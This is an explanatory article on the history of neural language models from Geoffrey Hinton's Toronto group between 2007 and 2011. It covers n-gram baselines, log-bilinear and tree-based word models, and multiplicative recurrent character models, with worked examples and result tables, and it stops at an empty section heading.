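# Neural language models from Geoffrey Hinton's group, 2007–2011

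## What did language models and Hinton's family-trees network look like before 2007?

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word or character, given the text so far. Between 2007 and 2011, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and his students at the University of Toronto published three papers on building such models from neural networks. A neural network is a program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another, and it learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. Andriy Mnih and Hinton wrote the first two papers, on predicting words, in 2007 and 2008. Ilya Sutskever, James Martens and Hinton wrote the third, on predicting characters, in 2011. Today's large language models are also trained to predict what comes next.

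Engineers wanted language models for speech recognition long before people used them as chatbots. *Learning to predict the next word*, a set of lecture slides by Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, explains that the sound alone often fits several words equally well, so the recogniser also needs information about which words are likely to come next. *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), gives the example of "I will be back soonish" and "I will be bassoon dish". A language model can rank the two by multiplying the probabilities of the successive words in each sentence to get a probability for the whole sentence.

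### Counting words

For decades the standard tool was the n-gram model, a language model built from smoothed counts of short word sequences in the training text. The commonest kind, the trigram model, has a context of two words (the context being the preceding words or characters that a model uses to make its prediction). It estimates the chance of "slept" after "the dog" by division:

P(slept | the dog) = count of "the dog slept" ÷ count of "the dog"

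Suppose a training text contains "the cat" ten times, four of them followed by "slept", and "the dog" five times, never followed by "slept". The table then gives "slept" a probability of 4/10 = 0.4 after "the cat" and 0/5 = 0 after "the dog". Any sentence containing "the dog slept" therefore gets a probability of zero, even though dogs do sleep.

Smoothing is the repair. In its simplest form, which Mnih (2008), in *Applications of Machine Learning to Language Modeling*, sets out for students, the model mixes the trigram estimate with one that looks at only the last word:

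P(slept | the dog) = λ × (estimate from "the dog") + (1 − λ) × (estimate from "dog")

Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The mixture can also include the overall frequency of "slept" and a small, equal probability for every word in the vocabulary. A related method, back-off, uses the shorter context only when the count for the longer one is too small.

Either way the probability is no longer zero, but the model still has no link between cats and dogs, because it treats each word as an arbitrary symbol, equally different from every other. If "dog slept" never occurs in the text, the estimate depends on how common "slept" is in general. The four sentences about the cat raise that frequency slightly, but this makes "slept" more likely after any word, including "refrigerator".

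A little more text does not solve the problem. Jurafsky and Martin tabulate word pairs from 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-information system. Although they chose eight words that go together, including "want", "eat", "Chinese" and "food", half of the 64 possible pairs never occur in those sentences. Counts are even sparser for longer sequences. In *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, Goodman (2001) compared the available refinements and found that one smoothing method, Kneser-Ney, was best in every situation he examined. But the gains from longer sequences levelled off at about five words, and there were none past seven.

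### Measuring the error

Perplexity is the usual measure of error in word prediction, and lower is better. It is the geometric average of 1/P, where P is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. This is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely words.

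For characters, researchers more often quote bits per character, the average number of bits needed to encode each character, calculated as the average of −log₂ P. Three characters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 average (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2 bits per character. Raising 2 to this number gives the perplexity, here 2² = 4, so lower is better for both measures. Guessing with equal probability among 26 letters and a space takes log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits per character.

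Two models' perplexities are comparable only if the models are tested on the same text with the same vocabulary, because treating all rare words as one symbol makes the text easier to predict.

### The family-trees network

Hinton came to the question of similarity from cognitive science. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986), written while he was at Carnegie Mellon University, began from two theories of concepts. In the first, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, and the natural way to build the network is to give each concept a single unit. In the second, a concept is a set of features, and the network represents it as a pattern of activity over many units. The advantage of patterns is that changing the connections for one concept also affects every concept with a similar pattern, so new knowledge spreads to where it probably applies.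 In earlier demonstrations the experimenter had picked suitable patterns by hand, but Hinton wanted the network to find them. A learned list of numbers that represents a word or other symbol in this way is called a feature vector, embedding or distributed representation.

Hinton used two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. He expressed the trees as three-term statements, such as "Colin has-father James", using twelve relationships (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew, niece). The network received the first two terms and had to produce the third.

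The input layer had 24 units for people and 12 for relationships, with exactly one unit on in each group. Under this coding, Colin was no more similar to his sister Charlotte than to anyone else. The 24 person units fed one group of six units, and the 12 relationship units fed another. When Colin's input unit was on, the activities of the first six units were his feature vector. Both groups of six fed a central hidden layer of 12 units, where the features of the person and the relationship could interact. That layer fed six units for features of the answer, which fed 24 output units, one for each person.

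Every unit above the input added up its inputs, each multiplied by the strength, or weight, of its connection, and converted the total x into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The weights began as small random numbers. The training method, back-propagation, compared the outputs with the right answers and worked backwards through the layers to find how a change in each weight would change the error. It then adjusted every weight slightly to reduce the error.

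The trees yielded 104 cases, of which Hinton used 100 for training and kept back four. He ran through the 100 cases 1,500 times, shrinking every weight by 0.2% after each update so that connections of no use faded and the remainder became readable. (Without the shrinking, 573 passes brought the error down to a negligible level.)

In a later interview with Tom Mitchell, Hinton recalled 112 examples, 104 for training and eight for testing. The 1986 papers give different numbers and are more reliable. The confusion probably comes from the trees, which produce 104 questions. Eight of these have two right answers, because each of the four youngest people has two uncles and two aunts. Counting each answer separately makes 112, the figure Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) give for the same set of relationships in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*.

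*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the *Nature* paper that made back-propagation widely known, used the same network as an example and described what three of its six person units had learned. One separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, and Hinton points out that it gave the middle generation an intermediate level of activity. A third encoded the branch of the family. The input specified none of these features. Most of the units ignored nationality, so an English person's vector was very similar to that of the Italian in the same position, and whatever the network learned from one tree carried over to the other.

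None of the six units encoded sex, which surprised Hinton at first. He explains that the relationship already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is a woman no matter whose aunt she is), and one of the relationship units only predicted that sex.

With features like these, a few general regularities can replace many separate facts. If the person is in the third generation and the relationship is to someone one generation up, the answer is in the second generation. Hinton called this kind of step a micro-inference. Several of them together narrow 24 candidates to one or two.

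Hinton ran the whole procedure twice, from different random starting points. One run got all four held-out cases right and the other got three, counting a case as right if the correct output unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below it. Rumelhart and colleagues mention only the perfect score. Both scores are far better than chance for a choice among 24 people. Simple association cannot explain them, because the person named in each test question had never appeared with the correct answer in training. Any method that relied on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would have tended to choose someone else.

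Still, four questions asked twice are weak evidence of generalisation, and Hinton later thought less of the result. Paccanaro and Hinton write that the network had trouble when more than four statements were held out, and that it typically made one or two errors even with four. Their replacement represented each person as a vector and each relationship as a matrix, a grid of numbers. Multiplying the person's vector by the matrix gave an approximation to the answer's vector. This method completed the original family-tree task perfectly with 12 statements held out.

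Hinton now describes the 1986 network as a tiny language model, but it did not produce probabilities. Each output unit went on or off separately, and the correct output for "Colin has-aunt" was both Jennifer and Margaret. Training reduced the squared difference between the actual and desired activities, with activities above 0.8 counted as fully on and those below 0.2 as fully off.

### Learned word vectors on real text

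Words resemble the network's input units in that their form generally doesn't show which ones are similar in meaning. Hinton observed this about words in a 1986 footnote, noting that something therefore has to map the form to the meaning. He also saw that an ambiguous word such as "bank" can't be given a suitable representation without the rest of the sentence, a difficulty that his family trees did not raise.

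In Montreal, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) built a full probability model of word sequences and trained it on millions of words of ordinary text. This was the main contribution of their paper, *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, which extended a shorter paper that Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent had published in 2000 under the same title. The 2003 paper credited the idea of learned vectors to Hinton's 1986 paper and to work by Jeffrey Elman in 1990. It also cited earlier neural networks for language, including one by Jürgen Schmidhuber that predicted the next character to compress text.

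Their network looks up a feature vector for each context word in a table, which all positions in the context share, and joins the vectors end to end. A hidden layer combines them. The output layer then computes a score for every word in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one:

P(word i) = e^(score of i) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all words

For instance, three candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts the table of vectors and the rest of the network together to raise the log probability of the word that came next. This avoids a weakness of the squared error that Hinton had used. He explains in his lecture slides that a unit of the 1986 kind that should be at 1 but is almost at 0 gets hardly any correction, whereas with the softmax and log probability the correction to each score is the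 gap between the probability and its target.

Unlike the earlier models, the network of Bengio and colleagues can use what it learns from a sentence about a cat to predict one about a dog. Their example is "The cat is walking in the bedroom" and "A dog was running in a room". If "cat" and "dog" have nearby vectors, and so do the other corresponding words, training on the first sentence raises the probability the network gives the second, because a small change in the vectors makes only a small change in the output. The model also stays a manageable size. A complete table for ten-word sequences from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need about 10⁵⁰ entries, while the number of parameters in the network grows only in proportion to the size of the vocabulary and the length of the context.

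They tested it on the Brown corpus, a varied collection of English texts, and on Associated Press news.

| | Brown corpus | AP News |
|---|---|---|
| Words of training text | 800,000 | about 14 million |
| Vocabulary | 16,383 | 17,964 |
| Perplexity, best n-gram model | 312 | 117 |
| Perplexity, network averaged with a trigram model | 252 | 109 |

The best n-gram model's perplexity was thus about 24% higher than the network's on Brown, and they put the gap at about 8% on AP News. On Brown the advantage did not depend on the averaging, since the best network alone reached 268. The Brown comparison is also more informative because the n-gram model there sorted words into 500 classes and so already had a crude measure of similarity. Increasing the context from two words to four lowered perplexity from 293 to 279 for one version of the network, but barely changed it for the Kneser-Ney models.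 For AP News they give no score for the network alone. The smaller margin there fits Mnih's later remark that neural models do best against n-grams when training text is scarce. But the AP News network had made only five passes through its text and showed no sign of overfitting, so it may have improved with more training.

Training of the AP News network stopped after five passes through the data because those took about three weeks on 40 processors. An n-gram model can look up the probability of one word without computing the others, but the network's softmax had to score every word in the vocabulary because its denominator sums over all of them. Each of the 17,964 words needed 561 operations, or about ten million operations for every word of text, and this output step took 99.7% of the computation. Doubling the vocabulary would have nearly doubled the computation for each prediction.

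In their 2003 paper, Bengio and colleagues sketched two changes to this output layer. The network they tested had feature vectors only for the context words. Each candidate for the next word had a separate set of output weights, so the model made no use of similarities among the candidates. They proposed a variant that gives the candidates feature vectors too, though this alone would not reduce the computation needed for the softmax. For speed, they suggested arranging the vocabulary as a tree and reaching a word by a series of choices, about 14 two-way choices for 17,964 words. Mnih and Hinton adopted feature vectors for the candidates in their 2007 log-bilinear model and the tree in their 2008 one.

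## How did Mnih and Hinton predict the next word?

Bengio and colleagues had used a hidden layer to turn the context words' feature vectors into a score for each candidate next word. In *Three New Graphical Models for Statistical Language Modelling*, Mnih and Hinton (2007) tried three other ways to compute these scores. Each of their models also represents the next word with a feature vector, taken from the same table as the context words' vectors. Sharing the table reduces the number of parameters and forces each vector to capture properties that hold for a word in any position. Mnih and Hinton also expected vectors for the predicted words to help with very large vocabularies, but they left testing this for later.

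### Two models with hidden units

Two of the three models were restricted Boltzmann machines. These networks have hidden units that turn on or off at random, with probabilities that depend on their inputs. Each combination of words and hidden states has an energy, and combinations with lower energy are more probable. Calculating the probability of a next word requires summing over all the hidden states. With 1,000 hidden units there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of these states, but because the hidden units are not connected to one another, the sum reduces to a product with one factor per unit.

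Feature vectors reduced the number of weights in the network. If 1,000 hidden units connect directly to 18,000 possible words in three positions (two context words and the next word), the network needs 54 million weights. It needs only 2.1 million if each word has a vector of 100 numbers and the hidden units connect to those vectors instead.

Mnih and Hinton trained these models with an approximate method, contrastive divergence. The network sets its hidden units from the real next word, then uses them to produce a guess at that word. Training makes the real word more probable and the guess less so. A temporal version adds connections from the hidden units at one point in the text to those at the next. Its context is still two words, but these connections can carry information about earlier words to the prediction.

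### The log-bilinear model

The log-bilinear model has no random hidden units. It predicts the next word's feature vector, r̂, as a linear function of the context words' vectors:

r̂ = Σ Cᵢrᵢ

Here rᵢ is the vector for the context word in position i, and Cᵢ is a learned matrix for that position. Each word w in the vocabulary gets the score r̂·r_w + b_w. The dot product r̂·r_w multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results, so it is large when the vectors point the same way. The bias b_w reflects how common the word is overall. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

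Suppose that the context is "the dog", that vectors have only two numbers, and that "the" has the vector (1, 0) and "dog" has (0, 2). To keep the arithmetic short, let the two matrices be plain multipliers, 0.5 for "the" and 1 for "dog", and let all the biases be zero. Then

r̂ = 0.5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 2) = (0.5, 2)

If there are only three candidates for the next word, their probabilities are as follows.

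| Candidate | Vector | Score | e^(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slept | (0, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.37 |
| ran | (1, 1) | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.62 |
| of | (1, −1) | −1.5 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

If the next word in the training text was "slept", training moves r̂ in the direction of the vector of "slept" minus the probability-weighted average of the candidates' vectors. Here that is (0, 1) − (0.63, 0.98) = (−0.63, 0.02), so training lowers the first number in r̂ and barely changes the second. It does this by adjusting the matrices and the vectors of "the" and "dog", and it adjusts the candidates' vectors at the same time.

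With vectors of 100 numbers, each additional context word adds one matrix of 10,000 weights. This is small compared with the 1.8 million numbers in the table of vectors, so longer contexts are more practical than in an n-gram model.

### The Associated Press experiments

Mnih and Hinton compared the models with n-gram models on the same Associated Press text that Bengio and colleagues had used. They first trained all three kinds on 10 million words, then trained only the log-bilinear model on the full 14 million, because it was much faster to train than the Boltzmann machines.

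| Model (words of context) | Perplexity, 10 million training words | Perplexity, 14 million training words |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann machine (2) | 169.4 | – |
| Temporal Boltzmann machine (2) | 127.3 | – |
| Log-bilinear (2) | 132.9 | – |
| Log-bilinear (5) | 124.7 | 117.0 |
| Log-bilinear (10) | – | 107.8 |
| Kneser-Ney n-gram (2) | 124.3 | 129.8 |
| Kneser-Ney n-gram (4) | – | 123.2 |
| Kneser-Ney n-gram (5) | 116.2 | 123.5 |
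| Kneser-Ney n-gram (8) | – | 124.6 |

In the first experiment, the best n-gram model beat the log-bilinear model, 116.2 to 124.7. In the second, both log-bilinear models beat every n-gram model. The two experiments used different test sets, so their scores are not directly comparable. The extra text in the second experiment is unlikely to be the whole reason for the reversal, since the n-gram models had it too and scored worse than before. Mnih and Hinton attributed part of the change to the learning rate (the size of the steps in training), which they reduced further towards the end of the second experiment. The log-bilinear model in the first experiment probably hadn't finished learning.

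Averaging a network's predictions with those of the best n-gram model helped in every case. In the first experiment, the temporal Boltzmann machine gave the best average, with a perplexity of 95.6, so Mnih and Hinton dropped it because it was slow, not because it was inaccurate. Two percentages in their paper are too high. They report that adding temporal connections reduced perplexity by 33% and that averaging reduced it by 21%, but the first reduction, from 169.4 to 127.3, is 25%, and the second, from 116.2 to 95.6, is 18%. They seem to have divided by the smaller number each time.

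The second experiment used the same training and test sets as Bengio and colleagues. After averaging with an n-gram model, the log-bilinear model with five context words scored 97.3, compared with 109 for the earlier network. The improvement over n-gram models is less certain, because Bengio and colleagues had reported 117 for their best n-gram model on this test set, whereas Mnih and Hinton got 123.2. They suggest the difference may come from their software, which had trouble with very long texts, so they had to cut each set into 1,000 pieces. On its own, the five-word model only matches the score of 117, though the ten-word model is still 8% better.

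The log-bilinear model adds up a separate contribution from each context word, so one context word cannot change the effect of another. In *Improving a statistical language model by modulating the effects of context words*, Zhang, Mnih and Hinton (2008) illustrate the problem with the sequence "was Tuesday . We gathered together". Because of the full stop, "was" and "Tuesday" matter much less than "We gathered" for predicting "together". They added a small gating network that takes in all five context vectors and multiplies each word's contribution by a number between 0 and 2. This reduced perplexity from 117.0 to 104.3. A seemingly more general design, in which the hidden units changed r̂ directly, reached only 110.1. The transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's large language models, also weights context words by their content, though this resemblance is not in itself evidence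 of influence.

### Replacing the softmax with a tree

The five-word model was still very slow. Mnih and Hinton (2008) report in *A Scalable Hierarchical Distributed Language Model* that one pass through the 14 million words took 6,420 minutes, or almost four and a half days. The softmax again accounted for most of the computation.

In *Hierarchical Probabilistic Neural Network Language Model* (2005), Morin and Bengio had already arranged the vocabulary as a binary tree. They started from WordNet, a hand-made database that classifies words by the kind of thing they name. They chose one parent by hand for each entry that had several, then used clustering to make the tree binary. On about a million words of text, their model was more than a hundred times faster than the network of Bengio and colleagues, but its predictions were considerably worse. Mnih and Hinton thought the model's main weakness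 was how its tree was built, and wanted to learn the tree from the text alone.

In their hierarchical log-bilinear model, the words are the leaves of the tree. Each branching point, or node, has its own vector q and bias b. The model computes r̂ from the context words as before, and the probability of going left at a node is

P(left) = 1/(1 + e^−(r̂·q + b))

The probability of a word is the product of the probabilities of the turns on the path to it. The probabilities of turning left and right sum to one at every node, so the probabilities of all the leaves also sum to one, and the model doesn't need a softmax over the vocabulary.

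In the earlier example, r̂ = (0.5, 2). Suppose the top node of the tree leads right to "of" and left to a second node, which leads left to "ran" and right to "slept". The top node has the vector (0, 2), the second node has the vector (1, 0), and both have a bias of zero. Their scores are 4 and 0.5, so the probability of going left is 0.98 at the top node and 0.62 at the second.

- ran: 0.98 × 0.62 = 0.61
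- slept: 0.98 × 0.38 = 0.37
- of: 0.02

These are close to the probabilities from the softmax. In a lecture on the model, Mnih describes a node's vector as capturing the difference between the words on its left and those on its right. In the example, (1, 0) is the vector of "ran" minus the vector of "slept", so the odds between those two words are the same as with the softmax.

A tree with three leaves saves no work, but with the full vocabulary the model makes about 14 turns instead of computing 17,964 scores. Training is also faster, because each example changes only the node vectors on the paths to the right word. Finding the probabilities of all the words still requires visiting every node. The blog post *A NIPS paper* recommended the method outside language too, because any model that predicts one of very many possible events has the same difficulty with the softmax.

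### Building the tree

A good tree puts words that occur in similar contexts close together. But counts of long contexts are too sparse for comparing words, just as they are too sparse for n-gram models. To avoid this problem, Mnih and Hinton first trained a model on a random tree. That model produces a prediction r̂ for every context in the training text. For each word, they averaged r̂ over all the places where the word came next, which gave 100 numbers describing the word's contexts.

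They then sorted the words from the top down. An algorithm fitted two bell-shaped clusters to the averages and divided the words between them, then did the same within each group until each group had only two words. This took a few minutes for nearly 18,000 words. The simplest rule split every group in half. An adaptive rule put each word in the cluster it fitted better, even if this made the tree lopsided.

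Another version of the adaptive rule put a word in both clusters when the choice between them was unclear. The widest setting did this whenever the word's probability of belonging to one cluster was between 0.1 and 0.9. The word then appears at several leaves, and its total probability is the sum of the probabilities of those leaves. Morin and Bengio had proposed repeating words but had not implemented it. One reason to repeat words is that a word with several senses or uses may belong in several places. Another is that no single hierarchy can express all the relationships between words, so Mnih and Hinton also built two or four trees with the same rule and joined them into one.

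All the tree models in this comparison used five context words.

| Model | Perplexity | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Random tree | 151.2 | 4 |
| Balanced tree | 131.3 | 4 |
| Adaptive tree | 127.0 | 4 |
| Adaptive tree with repeated words | 123.3 | 7 |
| Two such trees joined | 115.7 | 16 |
| Four such trees joined | 112.1 | 32 |
| Log-bilinear model without a tree | 117.0 | 6,420 |
| Best n-gram model | 123.2 | – |

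Even with a random tree, the model had a far lower perplexity than a model that ignored the context, which scored 602. Learning the tree lowered perplexity considerably more. Longer vectors did not make up for a bad tree, since a random tree with 100 numbers per vector had a higher perplexity (151.2) than a balanced one with 50 (141.7). However, a single learned tree only matched the best n-gram model. The model did better than the flat log-bilinear model, which has no tree, only when Mnih and Hinton joined several trees. The four joined trees have 121,980 nodes, each with its own vector, so the model has more than seven times as many parameters as the flat one.

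The largest tree was still 200 times faster than the flat model, partly because Mnih and Hinton also made the matrices Cᵢ diagonal, so that each number in a context word's vector affects only the same number in r̂. Computing r̂ from five words then takes 500 multiplications instead of 50,000. This would have saved very little in the flat model, because the softmax needs about 1.8 million, but it makes a great difference with a balanced tree, which needs only about 1,400 for its turns. A rough count of multiplications suggests that the tree alone would have been about 36 times faster than the flat model, and the tree with diagonal matrices more than 900 times faster.

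The Toronto group's flat model with ten context words was more accurate than the best tree. It had scored 107.8 on the same test set, and Mnih and Hinton did not report results for a tree with that many context words.

When Mnih and Hinton inspected the trees, they found that the words with the most leaves were mostly fairly rare ones that the algorithm had trouble placing, not words with several distinct senses. They thought averaging was probably the reason, since a single average vector for "bank" would hide the difference between its financial and riverside contexts.

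### Later uses of the word models

Turian, Ratinov and Bengio soon used the vectors for another task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. For their 2010 paper, *Word representations*, Mnih trained a hierarchical model on 37 million words of Reuters news, and they gave its vectors to an existing name-finding program as extra input. This raised the program's F1 score, a combined measure of missed names and false alarms, from 84.4 to 88.1. An older method that sorts words into clusters by counting word pairs did slightly better, at 88.5.

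Mnih himself went back to the flat model. Mnih and Teh (2012), in *A fast and simple algorithm for training neural probabilistic language models*, gave as their reason that a good tree is hard to find. They kept the softmax but avoided computing it in training, using a method called noise-contrastive estimation. For each real next word, the computer draws k noise words at random according to their overall frequency, and the model learns to tell the real word from the noise. It takes the probability that a word is real to be

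P_model ÷ (P_model + k × P_noise)

For example, if the model gives a word a probability of 0.02, the word's overall frequency is 0.001 and k is 5, the result is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 5 × 0.001) = 0.8. Strictly, P_model should include the softmax's denominator, but Mnih and Teh found that they could set the denominator to 1 during training with no loss of accuracy. On a standard collection of about 930,000 words, training with 25 noise words took 1.5 hours instead of 21 and gave almost the same perplexity (163.1 against 163.5). The method speeds up only training, so they still had to compute the full softmax to measure perplexity.

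The word models also contributed to word2vec, Google's very fast method for learning word vectors. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced its two designs. CBOW predicts a word from the average of the surrounding words' vectors, and Skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle. Both aim to produce good vectors, not to estimate the probability of the next word.

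Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, credit prediction by tree to Morin and Bengio and cite Mnih and Hinton on how much the shape of the tree matters. They use a tree that gives the most frequent words the shortest paths, whatever the words mean, instead of a learned tree. They also offer an alternative to the tree, negative sampling, which they present as a simplification of noise-contrastive estimation, citing Mnih and Teh. Dyer (2014), in *Notes on Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling*, explains that negative sampling lacks noise-contrastive estimation's guarantee of approaching the correct probabilities as the data grow, so it is useful for learning word vectors but not for estimating a language model in general.

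CBOW looks like a log-bilinear model without the matrices, a comparison Mnih drew after word2vec had appeared. In 2013, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu's *Learning word embeddings efficiently with noise-contrastive estimation* simplified the log-bilinear model until it matched CBOW and Skip-gram in everything but the tree. On analogy questions such as "Germany is to Berlin as France is to what?", their version of Skip-gram got 59.7% right after just over a day of training, while the original got 53.8% after two days on a similar amount of text.

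Mikolov and colleagues compared word2vec's vectors with Mnih's and found their own visibly better, but the comparison was uneven. The Mnih vectors they used, which Turian and colleagues had put online, came from a model with a random tree trained on 37 million words, while word2vec was trained on about 30 billion.

Mnih later stopped using a single table for context words and predicted words, and his models of 2012 and 2013 have two separate tables. Press and Wolf (2016) revived the single table in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, under the name weight tying. They acknowledge that the log-bilinear model used it first, but say that Mnih and Hinton neither explained the choice nor tested its effect. The 2007 paper does give brief reasons, in its account of the Boltzmann machines, but it includes no test. Press and Wolf tested weight tying on a recurrent network, which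 processes text step by step and carries a hidden state forward. Tying cut the network's parameters from 66 million to 51 million and its perplexity from 78.4 to 74.3.

In word2vec, however, tying made the vectors worse. Words rarely occur next to themselves, but a vector has a large dot product with itself. In the worked example, "dog" would score 4 as the next word after "the dog", well ahead of "ran". A language model with layers or matrices between the two uses of the table can avoid this problem.

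*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, also used one table for both reading and predicting words. By then, credit for the idea had shifted to later researchers. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) attribute weight tying to Press and Wolf and to a paper by Inan and colleagues from the same period. They report that most open models with many billions of parameters now keep separate tables, while smaller ones often share one. In the Qwen3 family, for instance, the models with up to 4 billion parameters share a table and those with 8 billion or more do not. Their explanation is that early in training, the corrections from the output side are much larger than those from the input side, so a shared table becomes better suited to predicting words than to reading them.

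## How did Sutskever, Martens and Hinton generate text one character at a time?

Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011), in *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a network that predicts the next character from a hidden state of 1,500 numbers. The network updates this state after every character, so there is no fixed limit on how far back its context can reach. Mnih and Hinton's word models had a fixed context, usually five words. They also needed either a slow softmax over the whole vocabulary or a tree, and the character network needs neither.

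### Why characters?

With characters, the softmax covers only 86 symbols instead of perhaps 100,000 words. Hinton also wanted to avoid deciding what counts as a word. In his 2011 lecture slides, *Modeling text using a recurrent neural network*, he mentioned the difficulty of prefixes and suffixes, names such as "New York", and letter pairs such as "sn", which begins many words to do with the nose (sneeze, snort, snot). He argued that a program that could learn about the world from web pages should easily work out which letters form words.

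Characters have disadvantages too. Sutskever and colleagues accept that morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, are the right units for predicting grammar and meaning. Five English words take up roughly 30 characters, so a character model also has to carry information over more steps, which recurrent networks were notoriously bad at.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A standard recurrent network updates its hidden state h with the formula

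hₜ = tanh(U xₜ + W hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ represents the current character as a list of 86 numbers, with a 1 in that character's position and 0s everywhere else. U, W and b are learned weights, and the function tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. Another matrix turns hₜ into 86 scores, and the softmax turns these into probabilities for the next character.

Back-propagation trains such a network by treating it as a very deep network with one layer per character, all sharing the same weights. The error signal from a wrong prediction travels back through these layers, and each one multiplies it. Over 100 steps, multiplying by 0.9 each time would shrink the signal to about 0.00003 of its original size, while multiplying by 1.1 would grow it almost 14,000-fold. In a real network the multiplier is a matrix that changes from step to step, but the signal still tends to vanish or explode.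 Training cannot link a prediction to characters far back in the text if the signal vanishes, and the weight changes become unstable if it explodes.

In *Learning Recurrent Neural Networks with Hessian-Free Optimization* (2011), Martens and Sutskever cite earlier evidence that ordinary training of recurrent networks struggled even when the relevant input came only ten steps before the output. Most researchers had given up on these networks as a result. Long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, was an exception. An LSTM network has memory cells that carry their contents from step to step with a weight of 1, so the error signal passing through them neither shrinks nor grows. Gates control what the network writes to each cell, keeps in it and reads from it. Martens and Sutskever kept the standard units and changed the training method.

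### Hessian-free optimisation

Ordinary training, called gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the error. This works badly when the error is much more sensitive to some weights than to others. Suppose that there are only two weights, a and b, both starting at 1, and that the error is

½(100a² + b²)

The slopes are 100 for a and 1 for b. If each step is more than 0.02 times the slope, a overshoots zero by more each time and the error grows. With smaller steps, b shrinks by less than 2% at a time. Dividing each slope by its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, solves this problem. The curvatures here are also 100 and 1, so both weights change by 1 and reach the minimum in a single step.

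In a network the weights interact, so the curvature is a matrix, the Hessian, with an entry for every pair of weights. A network with 4.9 million weights has a Hessian with about 24 trillion entries. Hessian-free optimisation only needs the product of this matrix with one direction at a time, which it can compute without storing the matrix. Each product takes about as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass through the network.

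At each stage the method builds a bowl-shaped approximation to the error around the current weights. A procedure called conjugate gradient then uses the products to move towards the bottom of the bowl, choosing each new direction so that it does not undo progress in the earlier ones. It stops before reaching the bottom, and the method builds a new approximation from there. The method can take long steps in directions where the slope is tiny but the curvature is even smaller, whereas gradient descent hardly moves in those directions.

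The general technique was decades old when Martens adapted it to deep networks in 2010. In a recurrent network, a small change in W can have a large effect after hundreds of steps, and the approximation then fails. Martens and Sutskever therefore added structural damping, which penalizes changes to the hidden states. With this method, standard recurrent networks learned artificial tasks with gaps of 100 steps or more. They also did better than LSTM networks of similar size on music, speech and video of motion.

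### Letting each character choose the transformation

Even with better training, Sutskever and colleagues found a standard recurrent network disappointing at predicting characters. Adding hidden units helped, but not enough to justify the extra weights. They attributed this to the way the network takes in each character. In the formula above, the letter "i" adds the same 1,500 numbers to the calculation no matter what came before it.

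Their example is the ending "ing", which is likely after both "fix" and "break". Ideally the hidden states after these two words share a feature meaning "this could be the stem of a verb". If the next letter is "i", the network should then predict "n". The verb stem or the "i" alone is weak evidence for "n", but together they are strong evidence. Multiplication captures this better than addition. If each clue is worth 1 when present and 0 when absent, the product is 1 only when both are present, whereas the sum is 1 with just one.

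They therefore gave each character its own matrix for transforming the hidden state:

hₜ = tanh(U xₜ + W(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + b)

For 86 characters and 1,500 hidden units, this would take 86 × 1,500 × 1,500 weights, or about 194 million. Many of them would be redundant, since characters such as "8" and "9" should affect the hidden state in much the same way. The multiplicative recurrent network builds all 86 matrices from a shared set of 1,500 factors, a technique that Graham Taylor and Hinton had used in 2009 to model human movement. The update now has two stages:

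fₜ = (G xₜ) × (Q hₜ₋₁), multiplying matching entries

hₜ = tanh(P fₜ + U xₜ)

Each factor computes a weighted sum of the previous hidden state, using its row of Q. It multiplies this sum by its gain, a number stored in G that depends only on the current character. It then passes the product to the new hidden state through P.

Suppose one factor has learned to respond to verb stems, with a weighted sum of 0.9 after "fix", 0.8 after "break" and 0.1 after "the". If its gain is 2 for "i" and 0 for "t", its output is always 0 for a "t". An "i" gives 1.8 after "fix" and 1.6 after "break", which the network can use to predict "n". An "i" gives only 0.2 after "the", where the network should predict "r" instead because "thei" usually continues as "their".

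P and Q have 2.25 million weights each, and G has 129,000. With the input and output weights, the total is about 4.9 million, around a fortieth of the number in the 86 full matrices.

To test the new design, Sutskever and colleagues trained two small networks, one multiplicative and one standard, each with about 335,000 weights, on machine-learning papers. The multiplicative network reached 1.56 bits per character and the standard one 1.65. The design also made Hessian-free optimisation more useful. Because the model multiplies weights together, a very small weight paired with a very large one gets a huge slope, while the large one gets a tiny slope, and Hessian-free optimisation uses curvature to correct this kind of imbalance.

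### The test against compression programs

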